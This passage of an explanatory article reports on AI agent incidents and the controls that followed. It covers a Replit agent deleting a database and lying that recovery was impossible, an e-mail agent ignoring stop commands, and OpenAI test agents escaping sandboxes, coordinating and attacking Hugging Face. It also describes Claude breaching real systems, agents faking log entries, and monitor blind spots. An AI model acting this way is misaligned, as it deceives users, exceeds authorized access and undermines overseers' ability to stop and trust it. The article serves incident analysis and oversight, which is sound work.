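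Lemkin said that the agent also made up reports and user data and told him that recovery was impossible (SFist, 2025). He appears to have believed it, although Replit's documentation described a rollback that also restored the database, according to The Stack. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the company had backups and offered a "one-click restore". The agent's false answer could therefore have kept Lemkin from trying a remedy that worked. After such an incident, it is safer to look up recovery options in the documentation than to ask the agent.

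Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". Replit's fixes included making rollbacks safer and separating databases, presumably so that an agent working on an app can't reach the app's live data.

### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main e-mail inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but it deleted more than 200 messages from her main one.

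Yue said the agent lost her instruction when its software condensed the conversation to save space, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Anthropic warns of the same weakness in Claude Code. The larger inbox probably made the problem more likely by adding more text to the conversation, which would explain why the problem never appeared with the test inbox.

Yue repeatedly messaged the agent from her phone telling it to stop, but it didn't. She then ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and ended the program there. It isn't clear why her messages failed. They may have reached the model too late, or the model may have received them and continued anyway.

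The control that worked did not depend on the model, but Yue had to be at the computer to use it. An agent that deletes one message a second would delete dozens in under a minute and 200 in three minutes and 20 seconds. Revoking the agent's access to the mailbox might also have worked, and many e-mail providers let users do that from a phone.

### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes without open internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the agents could all reach a shared server that supplied software packages, and they used it to post messages to each other and to reach the internet.

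METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mostly to learn how the test was scored. Ajeya Cotra, who co-led the investigation, called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier ones, according to Defense One (2026).

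The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator access to the package server |
| June 27 | A security alert goes off; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity crashes the server; OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
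| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume on a rebuilt server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and discover its role in the attack |

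OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity on June 27. Staff traced it to the test and could have stopped it, but decided not to. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

On July 5, the company used external controls. It revoked credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and replaced the server, which also erased the agents' messages. But the managers in charge of the response did not understand the significance of the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They dealt with the compromised server and then let the tests resume, including tasks that may have been impossible. Less than 47 hours after the new server came online, agents were back on the internet through a route the repairs had not closed.

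Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. METR's records support the account that the agents lost access on July 13. But the attack was already slowing by then because many of the agents' runs had ended around the start of July 12, for reasons METR could not determine.

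OpenAI's alert on July 19 concerned its own systems, where agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because an attacker had used them, which is how OpenAI realized the attacker was its own test (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

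Shutting everything down took longer still. OpenAI blocked the test on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported shutting down all work involving the main model's family. On July 29 they found another version still running and shut it down too.

### Why many agents leave less time

Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). A large group of agents can succeed quickly even when most attempts fail. Suppose each attempt takes ten minutes and one in 1,000 succeeds. A single agent would need about a week on average (10,000 minutes), while 700 agents trying different things would need about 14 minutes. The real gain is smaller, because agents repeat and sometimes disrupt each other's work.

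Agents also share what they find with each other. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, by METR's count. On July 11, an agent first extracted secret data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC, and credentials from those servers were on the message board by 05:04. If someone had stopped that agent after half an hour, the others could still have used what it found. The agents later went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access on several clusters in under 13 hours.

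Ending one agent's run may not end its project. METR describes an agent that passed its notes to a newer one with the same task and a larger budget. The newer agent then organized work among hundreds of other agents.

The group also made individual agents less restrained. In OpenAI's account, one agent noted that the planned action was outside its task and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, but METR estimated that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents it counted on the board at that stage quickly joined the attack. To stop such a group, responders have to close the shared channel, revoke the shared credentials and stop all the runs at about the same time.

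### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. On July 30, it reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which had taken place in January and which Anthropic found in August.

An outside partner had built the test in all four cases. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access and were supposed to retrieve secret information from a practice target. A setup mistake had left the connection open, and the models broke into other organizations' real systems. Blocking internet access was the intended external control, but nobody had checked that it was in place.

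Nobody stepped in during the incidents, which were seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each. A person would have had time to intervene if someone had been watching or an alarm had gone off.

One model stopped its attack when it concluded that the systems were real. Anthropic reran it from points in the same record, and it continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the company thinks the model may have stopped by luck. In the January incident, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. A simple way to end the exercise might have prevented this.

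Anthropic at first described the three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It later judged the behaviour misaligned. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make that evidence clearer, the model still continued the attack unless the evidence was unambiguous. A warning sent during the run might therefore have failed, but disconnecting the network would have stopped the attack.

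### What a stop cannot undo

Stopping an agent does not undo its earlier actions. Some are easy to reverse. Replit could restore a database from a backup, and deleted e-mail often stays in a trash folder for a while. Others affect people or computers the owner does not control. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public repository, and ending the run would not have removed it from the 15 systems that installed it.

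Revoking a credential prevents further use but doesn't bring back what someone has already copied. The OpenAI agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and put some private data in public places.

Agents can also leave things behind that let other agents continue their activity. On July 19, agents running a different internal OpenAI model found security keys left from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access. During the clean-up, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

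The model itself may also retain behavior from before an intervention. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that the model's training had sometimes rewarded unauthorized communication between agents. Erasing the messages on July 5 could not remove behavior the model had learned. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of that model and of others derived from it.

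Much of the protection has to be in place before anything goes wrong. Backups help recover deleted data, and a short delay before an e-mail is sent or a file is permanently deleted gives people time to stop the agent. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause damage, for instance when it has moved only half the records in a database.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's most serious alerts now page responders at any hour. The most important change to its emergency procedure is that the company expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On June 27, the test continued while staff investigated the alert and after they had finished. Under the new rule, responders who feel sure that an alert is harmless can still let a test run.

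Thirty minutes is a short time for a person to respond, but a group of agents can spread stolen credentials in 26 minutes. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers the page, and it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases. Another tool would halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, so that staff don't have to search for each one as they did in July.

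OpenAI had not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the tests in this incident. In August, it began requiring them for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools. In October, OpenAI said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable than Sol. The two statements therefore cover slightly different runs.

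The company also tightened its sandboxes and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. As of late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. The company is training models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

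Better instructions also help. OpenAI found that using the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. If 700 agents would otherwise have joined an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. That might be too few to form a large group, but one agent can still do serious damage.

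Anthropic now has live monitors that can block actions, and it has set requirements for partners that test its unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic has added tests modelled on its own incidents. In a simulated version of the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Training has improved the models' behaviour, but they still fall far short of being safe without external controls.

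### Using models to monitor models

OpenAI wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", and it is using much more computing power for models that monitor other models. The volume of records alone is a strong reason to automate monitoring. In its widest search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person reviewing one of those every ten minutes would need about 770 working years. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack on its systems in hours instead of days.

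OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident in detail, and it is harder to know whether monitors would detect a new kind of incident.

Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Claude Code's automatic reviewer, which doesn't see an agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Hiding the explanations therefore removes one source of error but doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

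METR ran into similar problems when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts. The model made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. The same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the researchers on purpose. Yet they had only six days at OpenAI and considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible.

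The records a monitor reads may also be wrong. METR found that agents had faked some entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, though only in small tests. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it saw had affected the logs its monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received.

False alarms limit when a company can let a monitor stop an AI agent automatically. A monitor that wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000 would raise about 48,000 false alarms across 481 million transcripts, compared with the seven runs in which Anthropic found a serious incident. Pausing a test does little harm, so a company can tolerate many false alarms there. It would need a much more accurate monitor to shut down a customer's agent automatically in the middle of a job, or it could use a less drastic response, such as withdrawing a single permission.

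Safeguards can also hinder responders. When Hugging Face gave its attack logs to commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use an open model on its own machines, and it advises others to have one ready before an incident.

Fixing each failure as it appears has also drawn a broader objection. In July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused internal access to a long-running model after failures its tests had missed, and had used those failures to build new tests. A commentary in the newsletter thezvi accepted this approach as a way to find the underlying problem, but compared patching one issue after another to "sitting on a time bomb". The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent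 researchers investigate the most serious, including how the behaviour arose in training. METR's review at OpenAI did not cover that question, but Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to staff and records for an investigation of the four Claude incidents.
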